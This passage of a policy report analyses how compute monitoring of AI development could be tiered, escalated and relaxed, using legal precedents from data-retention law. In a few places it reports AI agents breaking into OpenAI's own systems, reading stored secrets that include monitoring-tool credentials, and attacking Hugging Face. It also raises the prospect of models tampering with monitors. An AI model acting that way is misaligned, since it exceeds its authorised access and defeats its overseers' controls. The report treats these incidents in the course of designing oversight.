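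If critics are right that any installed system will eventually be put to new uses, then its downsides include those of every later use, not only the use that Parliament or Congress debated. Nobody can estimate those downsides well, which is a reason to prefer equipment that can do little beyond its original purpose, such as a device that returns only a yes or a no.

### Duties on developers alone

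Another group would regulate the companies that build the most capable models, rather than compute. The 2026 record supports their case, because OpenAI's own logs contained everything officials needed to know about the July agents, and OpenAI could apply the remedies itself. A law could require developers to monitor their agents, report incidents quickly and protect employees who raise concerns. Cloud providers and their other customers would not have to do anything. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protection could win large majorities in Congress.

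OpenAI's later measures suggest what such duties might include. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated systems now monitor the reasoning and actions of its strongest models during tool use in training and evaluations. If the systems flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Before July, it had not monitored all such runs.

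These duties suit the July breach better than compute monitoring does, but they depend on knowing who the developers are and where they work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run safeguards on the computers its auditors see and switch them off on others. He therefore thinks that almost any rule on AI development, including one about safeguards, needs a verified account of a company's compute. Verification matters more for a company with a strong reason to cheat than for one that cooperates willingly.

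Developer duties also don't cover companies that nobody has identified as developing dangerous models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Developer duties and compute monitoring therefore each cover cases the other misses, but a country that could adopt only one after July would have had more reason to start with developer duties.

### Installed but switched off

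OpenAI stepped up its monitoring much faster than a government would. On 7 August, after finding that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring from training and evaluations to everything the model did with tools. It could move quickly because it already had a monitoring system and could stop any work the system did not yet cover. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting for stricter security. A government cannot normally stop every large customer's work while providers install equipment, so its speed depends much more on what is already in place.

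Advance installation shortens I but leaves D and C unchanged. Suppose that it cuts I from 90 days to 5, and the total delay from 150 days to 65. Suppose also that serious harm is equally likely on each day after the capability first becomes detectable, if it has not happened yet. The chance that the new level is ready before the harm is then

P = e^(−T/M)

where T is the total delay and M is the average time to harm. Nobody knows M, so the table shows four possibilities.

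| Average time to harm | Nothing installed (150 days) | Installed but inactive (65 days) |
|---|---|---|
| **10 days** | Almost 0% | 0.2% |
| **60 days** | 8% | 34% |
| **1 year** | 66% | 84% |
| **5 years** | 92% | 97% |

Advance installation helps most when harm comes about two months to a year after the warning. With five years of warning, it adds five percentage points and may not be worth the fear it causes. With ten days, inactive equipment is nearly useless and only monitoring that is already running could help, so people who expect almost no warning should not be satisfied with this compromise.

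Much of the preparation involves no surveillance equipment. A legislature can pass the rules for every level and leave them dormant. Providers can write and test the software for level 2 without collecting any data. A government can train and vet inspectors who have no right to enter a company until a court grants it. These steps would remove a large part of the delay without creating a surveillance system that a later government could misuse.

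Level 3 is harder, because its sensors and chip features take years to install, and some cannot be bought at all. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review whose author says he is not an expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. An international pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. For now, the main way a government can prepare for level 3 is to get ready to compare written records.

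Where equipment does exist, a promise not to use it will convince few critics. Several conditions would make the promise more credible:

- **A visible off state.** An operator can leave a sensor without power or a data connection, so that anyone in the building can see that it is off. A setting in software is much harder for outsiders to check.
- **No stored data.** An inactive device that quietly records for later use is already monitoring.
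- **More than one key.** Activation could require the certifier's published finding and a code held by a court, with the operator present. The monitoring agency should hold no code that works alone.
- **Checks by sceptics.** A data protection authority could make surprise visits and publish what it finds. Its word would count for more than the monitoring agency's.
- **Timed drills.** Miotti proposes regular exercises in which regulators measure how long it takes to halt a training run. Monitors could do the same with dummy jobs, which would replace a guess about I with a measurement.

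A model capable enough to justify escalation might also be capable enough to interfere with the monitoring equipment, but it would have a harder time if the device stayed physically disconnected until somebody plugged it in by hand. Axios reported that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

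These conditions make secret use difficult, but they cannot stop a future legislature from ordering everything switched on permanently, though it would have to do so in public. They also mean that monitoring starts with no record of earlier activity. A training run can last for months, so if a company began one before the switch-on, part of it would have gone unobserved. Providers' billing data would fill some of the gap, but not for a developer with its own data centre.

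## What would show that monitoring can be relaxed?

Relaxing monitoring is harder to justify than tightening it. Models don't normally lose capabilities, and other developers can soon build equally capable models for less money, so relaxation has to depend on some other change.

### The same capability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better ways to design and train models, or better data to train them on. Cheaper chips lower the cost of training further. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

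If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a capability that first took C₀ operations takes, after t years,

C = C₀ ÷ r^t

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what a developer would need two years later. The figures are based on chips like those in the first worked example running for 90 days, and on Heim and Koessler's rental price of $70 million for 10^26 operations.

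| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after two years | Chips for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 161,000 | $350 million |
| **3-fold** | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 18,000 | $39 million |
| **6-fold** | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,500 | $10 million |
| **10-fold** | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,600 | $3.5 million |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws after about a year and a half. At the tenfold rate, it also falls below the EU's threshold within the two years.

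Nobody knows which row is right. The nine-month doubling that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites equals about 2.5-fold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between roughly threefold and fourfold. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that followers catch up at a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which some readers of the post considered too high.

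Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At those limits, a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take between 2 × 10^23 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. The range is so wide because companies often don't disclose their training compute and benchmarks go out of date within a few years.

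When individual models are compared, the apparent fall in training compute depends heavily on which earlier model is the starting point. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores similarly on Epoch's combined index of capabilities and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an 86th as much. Compared with OpenAI's GPT-5, which scores slightly higher and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the reduction is only about elevenfold. Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, and the GPT-5 estimate is equally so.

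Some of the compute savings come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A developer who restricts access to a dangerous model may slow its imitators, because they have fewer outputs to train on.

### Months until anyone can download it

Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not have to train anything. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The analysis counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading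 companies don't release all their best models.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models at cyberattacks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

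Later results suggest that the gap has not closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but struggled with the hardest steps of exploiting browser flaws. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict how soon an open model will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

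AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. A monitoring scheme has to take effect within the same period. In the earlier timing example, 150 days passed between the first possible detection and usable information, so an open-weight copy could arrive before the new level of monitoring began or only two months after.

A developer also cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private machines. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

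### The cost of keeping up

The authority has to keep lowering its limit to cover the same capability, because the compute needed to reach that capability falls over time. The specimen rule covers anyone who uses at least a tenth of the compute that trained the tested model, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. This tenfold margin lasts about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 15 months if it falls sixfold, and one year if it falls tenfold. After three years of sixfold declines, the authority would have to cover customers who use about 740 chips for 90 days. Many of them would be university groups or ordinary businesses, so the scheme would no longer be clearly targeted.

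Pilz and colleagues note that efficiency gains also help the largest developers, who can do more with their existing compute. Those developers will therefore probably discover the next dangerous capability first, even while an older one spreads. An authority could stop monitoring ever smaller users for the older capability and still watch the biggest training runs. For this to work, each finding must be able to expire separately. If two findings support level 2 and one expires, the level still applies, but only to the customers covered by the other finding.

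Five developments could justify relaxing monitoring. The original finding of dangerous capability may turn out to be wrong, defences may improve, or a less intrusive method may give the same assurance. Monitoring may also prove ineffective, or the capability may become so common that watching compute no longer helps. Only the first two would mean that the danger is smaller than the authorities had thought.

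### A mistaken finding

The best evidence that a finding of dangerous capability was mistaken is a specific fault in the original test, followed by a repeat without that fault in which the capability does not appear. Evaluators might discover, for example, that the model's training data contained the answers. People who did not run the first test should conduct the new one, using unpublished tasks. They should also test the model without its safety filters, since a developer could otherwise hide a capability by teaching the model to refuse.

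A fault in the evidence makes it less likely that the model is dangerous, but does not prove it safe. In the earlier probability example, two positive tests made it 88% likely that a model was dangerous. If one test proves worthless, the probability falls to 47%, which might still support level 2 for a few months but no longer supports level 3. If both prove worthless, it falls to the 10% assumed for any tested model, and the finding should lapse at once.

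A finding can also rest on a test of the wrong capability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known flaws, but trailed both on a benchmark for exploiting them. If the trigger was the ability to exploit flaws, a certifier who relied on the first benchmark would have overrated GLM-5.3.

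### Better defences

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they often get access earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

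A large number of repairs is ambiguous, though, because it could mean that few flaws are left or that there were far more than anyone thought. Certifiers could estimate the remainder as ecologists estimate the fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same program separately. One finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 20 are the same. The second team has rediscovered 40% of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about 40% of all of them:

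50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

The teams have found 70 flaws between them, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws and the estimate will be too low, so they should use different methods.

Repairs also don't protect users until they install them. If 300 million people use a program and 97% update within a month, nine million are still exposed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. But attackers can work backwards from the repair. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws without help. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done the same with repairs that Mozilla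 had published but not yet shipped, so users could not have updated in time. It produced exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A certifier applying the specimen rule's exit condition should therefore count a flaw as repaired only when most exposed machines have the update, and should check that the best available models fail against the updated systems. The machines that matter most may be the slowest to be updated. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

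Biological defences need a different test. If companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, inspectors could send them disguised orders and count how many get through. The companies would need to catch nearly all of them, because if each independently stops 95% of such orders, an attacker who tries 20 companies still has a 64% chance of getting an order through (1 − 0.95^20). That chance would be much lower if companies told each other about the orders they refuse. Pilz and colleagues also warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, so defenders with superior AI models might still fail. A certifier should therefore be slower to accept strong defences as a reason to relax monitoring for biological weapons than for software flaws.

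### A less intrusive method

An authority can make monitoring less intrusive even if the danger stays the same, provided it has another way to learn what it needs. The yes-or-no version of level 3 could replace raw job records once its technology is reliable. Duties on the developer might replace level 4 inspections if the danger shows up in the behaviour of the developer's agents.

To show that the new method is as good, the authority can run both for a while and plant violations for them to catch, such as dummy jobs with false declarations. The number of planted jobs matters. If a method catches all n of them, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

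(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

A perfect score on 30 jobs is therefore compatible with missing one violation in ten. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the authority would need about 300 jobs. It could start with records from companies that volunteer, because monitoring is more intrusive while two methods run at once.

A proposed replacement should be judged against how well the existing method works in practice. If reviewing raw records catches only 70% of planted violations, a yes-or-no check that catches 75% is good enough to replace it.

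### Monitoring that does not work

A year without any discovered violations is poor evidence for or against relaxing monitoring. Companies may have obeyed the rules, perhaps because officials were watching, or they may have broken them unnoticed. Planted jobs also help here by showing whether officials would have noticed violations. The authority should also record how it uses the information it collects. If two years of customer records never led to a test, a warning or an investigation, their value is doubtful even if they are accurate.

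Monitoring can be ineffective for one danger and still useful for another. Records of chip-hours would have revealed almost nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but job records could have confirmed OpenAI's later pause. A finding that monitoring is ineffective should therefore identify which purpose the records failed to serve, and end collection for that purpose.

An agency that wants to deepen monitoring after it has failed should have to show in a trial that the deeper level catches what the shallower one missed. Monitoring sometimes fails because it is too shallow, for instance if customers evade level 2 by splitting jobs between providers, but the failure of level 2 is not evidence that level 3 would succeed. If the agency can't show that the deeper level works better, the existing level should end, because a measure that doesn't serve its aim fails the first part of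 the proportionality test, however serious the danger is.

### A capability that everyone has

Eventually, so many people can use a capability that the authority monitors only a small fraction of them. If 50 organisations could train a model and the authority monitors 45, it covers 90% of the possible sources of harm. If 50,000 people can run an open-weight copy of that model and the authority monitors 500 large customers, it covers 1%.

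Certifiers would need evidence that somebody has published a model with the capability, that the model keeps it when run on ordinary hardware, and that it costs little to use. By AISI's figures, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Certifiers should also check whether large-scale use still matters. A customer with 10,000 chips can run many copies of the model at once and attack far more targets than someone with a home computer, so record-keeping may be worth continuing for the largest users after it ends for everyone else.

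Relaxing monitoring on this ground means admitting that it has failed, because the danger is as great as before or greater. The certifier should say so plainly in its published finding. Otherwise hospitals and software makers might take the return to level 1 to mean that they can relax too. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a time when dangerous capabilities are widely available, for example by building up defences. The money and staff released from monitoring could go to that work.

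This ground also gives a developer that dislikes close monitoring a perverse incentive to publish its model, because doing so could help end the monitoring. The law could remove part of that incentive by allowing monitoring of that developer to continue after it has ended for everyone else. Rules on releasing open-weight models would address the problem more directly, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing arrangement does not cover such models so far.

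### Who has to prove it?

Evidence on all five grounds will often be inconclusive, and whether monitoring continues then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that at each yearly review, the authority has a 20% chance of proving that monitoring is still needed, and the companies have a 20% chance of proving that it isn't. Monitoring then has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of surviving three reviews if the authority has the burden, and a 51% chance (0.8³) if the companies have it.

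The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the authority is that it is restricting people, most of whom had no part in creating the danger. The authority also has the monitoring records and the results of its own drills, while cloud customers can't find out, for example, how many hospitals have installed an update. Bearing the burden would also give the authority a reason to keep gathering evidence.

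The argument for placing the burden of proof on those who want monitoring relaxed is that someone has already demonstrated the dangerous capability, so it is reasonable to assume the danger continues until there is evidence against it. Developers also control much of that evidence. If the authority had to prove its case again every year, monitoring could lapse because a testing centre had lost its staff or budget, without any evidence that the danger had passed. Providers would then stop keeping the extra records, and nobody could recreate them if ending the monitoring proved to be a mistake.

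A sensible rule would require the authority to justify each renewal by showing that people are still exposed to the danger, that monitoring catches planted violations, and that no gentler method would work as well. The authority has this information or can collect it. It should not have to prove again that the model has the capability. Anyone who claims that the original finding was wrong, or who wants monitoring relaxed before the current level is due to expire, should have to produce evidence first. Otherwise, companies could force a new review every week.

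The authority should have to meet a higher standard of proof for more intrusive levels of monitoring. At level 2, it might be enough to show that monitoring is more likely than not to be useful. To keep inspectors inside a company at level 4, the authority should need strong evidence about that company. If the company withholds that evidence, its refusal can count against its request for relief, but not against cloud providers and customers who cannot supply the evidence.

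## Can monitoring lawfully be wound down, and does it happen?

Putting the burden of proof on the authority achieves little if monitoring continues when the authority fails to meet it. The outcome then depends partly on whether the law requires a government to end the measure or only allows it to, and on who has the power to end it. It also depends on whether there are legal rules for the records and equipment left behind, and often there are none.

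### When EU law requires an end

The Court of Justice allows general retention only while a country faces a serious and specific threat to national security, so an order has to end when the threat does. National law can add to that duty. French administrative law, for example, requires an authority to repeal a regulation that has become unlawful because the facts have changed. In practice, the government decides whether the facts have changed until someone takes it to court.

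A government that loses in court cannot count on a grace period. In his September Opinion on Belgium's law, Advocate General Szpunar recalled that only the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, can limit the period to which its rulings apply, and only in exceptional cases. According to the Court, he concluded that a national court may not keep incompatible rules in force even temporarily. The Court had already said the same about an earlier Belgian law in 2020.

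A compute scheme that failed in a European court would therefore have to stop at once, even if parliament needed six months to write a lawful replacement. Legislators could limit the interruption by giving each monitoring level its own legal basis. If judges then struck down the checks on declared jobs at level 3, the register at level 1 and the customer checks at level 2 would continue.

Governments have often been slow to obey, though. The Court annulled the Data Retention Directive in April 2014, but Mildebrath and González Vidal report that in November 2020 the European Parliament was still urging the Commission to act against countries that had not repealed the national laws based on it.

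The rules on old records are less clear than the rules on new ones. Mildebrath and González Vidal explain that under the 2016 ruling in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, companies must irreversibly destroy data at the end of the retention period. But that period runs separately for each record and can end after the order does. Under French law, when an order expires, companies still keep the data they have already collected for its full year, so they keep a record of a phone call made on the order's last day for another 12 months.

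That is hard to reconcile with the Court's view that keeping data always needs its own justification. If the threat has passed, the remaining records no longer serve the purpose companies kept them for.

None of these rulings requires anyone to remove equipment, so a law on compute monitoring would have to specify who disconnects the sensors in a data centre and who checks that they stay disconnected.

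### Asking the Commission to think again

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act lets a developer ask the Commission to reassess whether its model poses systemic risk, but only if the Commission designated that model individually. The developer must wait at least six months after the designation, and its request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

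The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may" decide whether to reassess the model, and the article sets no deadline for an answer. If nobody asks or the Commission does nothing, the designation continues. Under the specimen rule for software flaws, monitoring instead lapses after 12 months unless the certifier publishes new evidence.

The procedure also covers only models that the Commission designated by decision. Most developers that come under the Act's heavier duties do so because their training runs exceeded 10^25 FLOP. When they notify the Commission, they can argue that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the article gives them no right to a reassessment six months later.

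The other way to wind down monitoring is to change the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which better algorithms or more efficient hardware might make necessary. These developments could justify lowering the threshold, because a given capability takes less compute to reach, or raising it, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leading models as they improve.

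The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, which lets it adjust details of a law without a full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. An increase could therefore take six months after the Commission chooses a number, even if neither body objects.

The main gap for a compute scheme is that only developers can use the Article 52 procedure. That restriction makes sense when the duties fall on the developer alone. But if a finding about one model required cloud providers to keep records on their customers, those providers and customers would have the strongest reason to seek a reassessment and would need their own right to request one.

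### What a US agency has to show

In the United States, the effort needed to end a measure depends on how the government created it. A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order with a signature, without giving reasons. An agency rescinding a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision, just as it did when it made the rule.

The Supreme Court set the standard in a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. A federal agency had rescinded a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it doubted that the seat belts would do much good. The Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it never considered requiring airbags alone. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court added that an agency does not have to prove that its new policy is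 better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency must explain itself in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy.

This makes some grounds for relaxing monitoring easier to defend than others. An agency can say that hospitals have repaired their systems without revising its original finding about the model, but if it says the model was never dangerous, it has to explain what was wrong with its own evidence. The *State Farm* ruling also suggests that an agency should consider a narrower measure, such as keeping records only on the very largest customers, before abandoning monitoring altogether.

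Anyone affected by a rule can petition the agency to repeal it, so cloud providers could petition without relying on a developer. But courts are reluctant to overrule an agency that refuses. Export controls are more flexible because Congress has exempted them from most of these procedures.

Deleting the records is a separate problem. Federal agencies may destroy official records only under schedules approved by the National Archives. A promise to delete everything on the day monitoring ends could therefore conflict with the law unless Congress wrote the deletion into the statute or the agency obtained approval in advance. The problem is smaller if providers hold the records and the agency receives only those it requests.

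### A duty to keep watching?

Officials might fear being sued for relaxing monitoring too early. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities violate this duty if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to identified people from a criminal and fail to take reasonable steps within their powers. The duty also covers dangerous industries. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found that Turkey had not done enough to protect 39 people killed by a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where an expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier.

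A certified finding that a model can break into hospital networks would resemble that expert report. A government that ended monitoring while the hospitals were still exposed could no longer claim that it didn't know about the risk.

However, the duty requires only reasonable protection, and governments have considerable freedom in how they provide it. Under *Osman*, the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and the police must respect other people's rights when they prevent crime. The Court of Justice has also held that the duty to protect victims does not justify keeping everyone's communications data. No court appears to have ordered a government to continue mass surveillance on this ground.

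The duty should therefore affect how a government relaxes monitoring more than whether it may do so. If tests have shown that monitoring does not catch violations, ending it removes no protection. If monitoring ends because the capability has become common, the government should be able to show what it is doing instead, such as paying for hospitals to update their systems. The risk of a lawsuit is lower in the United States because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution creates no general duty to protect people from private violence.

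### France renews its one-year order

France's data retention orders expire after a year, the kind of limit that critics of surveillance usually ask for. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, examined the older rules, which had no such limit. Its press release on the judgment, *Données de connexion* (2021), states that the existing threat to national security justified general retention. But the court also told the government to keep reassessing the threat, according to the IAPP's *Council of State rules on data retention for national security threats* (2021).

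Parliament changed the law that July. The prime minister can now order companies to keep traffic and location data when there is a serious current or foreseeable threat to national security. An order can last up to a year, but the prime minister can renew it while the conditions are met and end it early if they are not.

For the companies, the change was mostly in the legal reason for keeping data. The French telecoms regulator, Arcep, observed that they were already keeping the additional data the new orders could cover, such as the date, time and duration of each communication. They had kept it for criminal investigations, which the Court of Justice no longer accepted as a reason for general retention.

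The government issued the first order in October 2021, in the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021), and replaced it a year later with the one in the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022). The renewal has two short articles, cites a serious and current threat in a single line, and offers no evidence. Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, complained that such a vague reference to a permanent risk turned the Court's exception into the rule.

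The telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile and two individuals asked the Conseil d'État to annul the renewal. The Conseil d'État (2023) fully reviewed whether the threat existed, although it could have checked only for an obvious error, and found plenty of evidence. There had been eight terrorist attacks since 2020, and the authorities had foiled ten more, three of them in 2022. The judges also cited instability in the Sahel, espionage linked to the war in Ukraine, growing activity by far-right and far-left extremist groups, and attempted cyberattacks on banks and industry.

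That threat was real, but the ruling shows why an expiry date may change little. The Conseil d'État held that the government can renew an order by showing that a serious threat exists, even if the threat has not changed in nature or intensity since the previous order. Because the judges accepted terrorism, espionage, extremism and cyberattacks together, a large country could probably produce such a list in any year.

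The judges also ruled late, on 30 June 2023, 252 days after the order took effect on 21 October 2022. Annulling it would have prevented only the last 113 days of retention under that order. The companies could have asked for an urgent suspension, but a judge would then have had to assess the threat in a hurry.

Some critics had expected this result. After the 2021 judgment, an article on about:intel called it a dangerous precedent and predicted that the government would systematically renew its orders. If French retention has become permanent, as Berthélémy and Lund maintain, the government must have issued a new decree every October, and the current one would be the sixth.

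### Denmark and the constant threat

Denmark's scheme is similar but has weaker review. *The new Danish data retention law*, by Lund, describes the scheme as it stood in June 2022. Lund firmly opposes it, but he cites the text of the law and the government's statements.

The Danish government acknowledged in March 2017 that its data retention law was incompatible with EU law, then postponed the revision five times. The new law, which took effect on 30 March 2022, lets the justice minister order general retention for up to 12 months if there is reason to believe that Denmark faces a serious threat to national security. For telephone services, companies had to keep the same traffic data as before, still for one year.

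The first order relied on the intelligence services' annual public threat assessment and on statistics about terrorism cases. Lund objects that the statistics describe the past, and that the assessments are very general and have found a "serious threat" from terrorism every year since the mid-2000s. A condition met every year for more than 15 years does little to limit a measure. If each order since then has run for a full year, Denmark is now on its fifth.

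A court reviews the order only if somebody sues the ministry, and Lund expects that the order could expire and a new one replace it before the court decides. The judges would also see only the unclassified evidence, so the government could renew an order based on intelligence that no judge had examined.

Two parts of the Danish system ended, for different reasons. One required internet providers to record the source and destination of every 500th packet of data that customers sent or received. The government repealed this requirement in June 2014, two months after the Court of Justice annulled the EU directive, but its official reason was that the police had been unable to use the enormous quantity of data. Attempts to bring the requirement back in 2015 and 2016 failed. If the official reason is true, the government ended this surveillance because it did not work, though it took almost seven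 years to do so.

A government can apparently stop searching records much faster than it can stop keeping them. On 5 April 2022 the Court of Justice rejected Denmark's argument that police could search data kept for national security to solve other serious crimes. The national police and the director of public prosecutions told their staff the same day to stop requesting the data, but the companies went on collecting it.

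The 2022 ruling also did not undo past police use of the data. Lund reports that courts had used evidence from the retention scheme in more than 10,000 criminal cases since 2007. According to Lund, the government did not plan to reassess these cases automatically, so convicted people would have to apply individually.

Denmark could have moved to targeted retention, but the systems for it weren't ready. The telecoms companies had said they would need 12 to 15 months to adapt them. Moving to a less intrusive level of monitoring can therefore take as long as moving to a more intrusive one. If officials don't prepare the less intrusive level in advance, they will have a practical reason to renew the intrusive one.

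### Thresholds that cover nearly everyone

Targeted retention might also have changed less than its name suggests. The Danish law divides the country into squares of three by three kilometres. Retention applies automatically in any square where the number of serious offences reported, or of residents convicted of them, exceeds 1.5 times the national average over three years. The police estimated that the law's geographical criteria would cover 11% of the country's area but 67% of its population, or 3.9 million people.

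This is because the law counts offences without adjusting for population. Denmark covers about 43,000 square kilometres, or some 4,800 squares, with an average of roughly 1,200 inhabitants each. Any square with more than about 1,800 people exceeds the limit even at an ordinary crime rate.

The criteria also compare each square with the national average, so they do not respond when crime falls everywhere. Suppose one square has 60 serious offences a year and the average is 30. If crime halves across the country, those figures fall to 30 and 15, but the square still has twice the average and remains under retention. A compute threshold pegged to the most capable current model would have the same flaw, because some developer always has a model at or near that level.

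In Belgium, the length of retention depends instead on absolute figures. Under a law of July 2022, the authorities count serious offences per 1,000 inhabitants in each judicial district or police zone and average the figure over the previous three years.

| Serious offences per 1,000 inhabitants a year | How long companies keep traffic and location data |
|---|---|
| **Fewer than 3** | No retention on this ground |
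| **From 3** | 6 months |
| **From 5** | 9 months |
| **From 7** | 12 months |

Of all the schemes described here, this comes closest to surveillance that tightens and loosens automatically with a published statistic. For example, if a district has had six offences per 1,000 inhabitants for years, companies keep data for nine months. If the rate then drops to two and stays there, the three-year average is 4.7 after one year, and the retention period falls to six months. After two years the average is 3.3, and the period stays at six months. After three years the average is two, and retention on this ground ends. The delay is long, but the reductions don't require a minister's decision.

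Whether such a rule limits anything depends on its thresholds, and Belgium's seem too low. The campaigners Berthélémy and Lund say the criteria cover almost the entire country, so the scheme is targeted only in name. No court has endorsed their view. Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld the geographical criteria in 2024, and the case now before the Court of Justice concerns other parts of the law.

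Before voting, legislators could test for this problem by checking whether a proposed trigger would have been met in each of the past five years or would cover nearly every large customer. Such a trigger describes normal conditions, so the monitoring tied to it will probably never end.

The Belgian law is also the country's third, because the two earlier ones were struck down after rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The EU may soon legislate again too. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission is assessing whether to create a new retention framework, 12 years after the Court annulled the last one. EPRS expects disputes over how to put the Court's graduated purposes and safeguards into practice, and over how long companies should keep the data.

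### The computers that outgrew their export controls

Oversight of computing has shrunk before. During the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, because buyers might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and it kept raising the limit. These were the limits for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

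| Decision | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| **January 1996** | 7,000 MTOPS |
| **July 1999** | 12,300 MTOPS |
| **February 2000** | 20,000 MTOPS |
| **August 2000** | 28,000 MTOPS |
| **January 2001** | 85,000 MTOPS |
| **January 2002** | 190,000 MTOPS |

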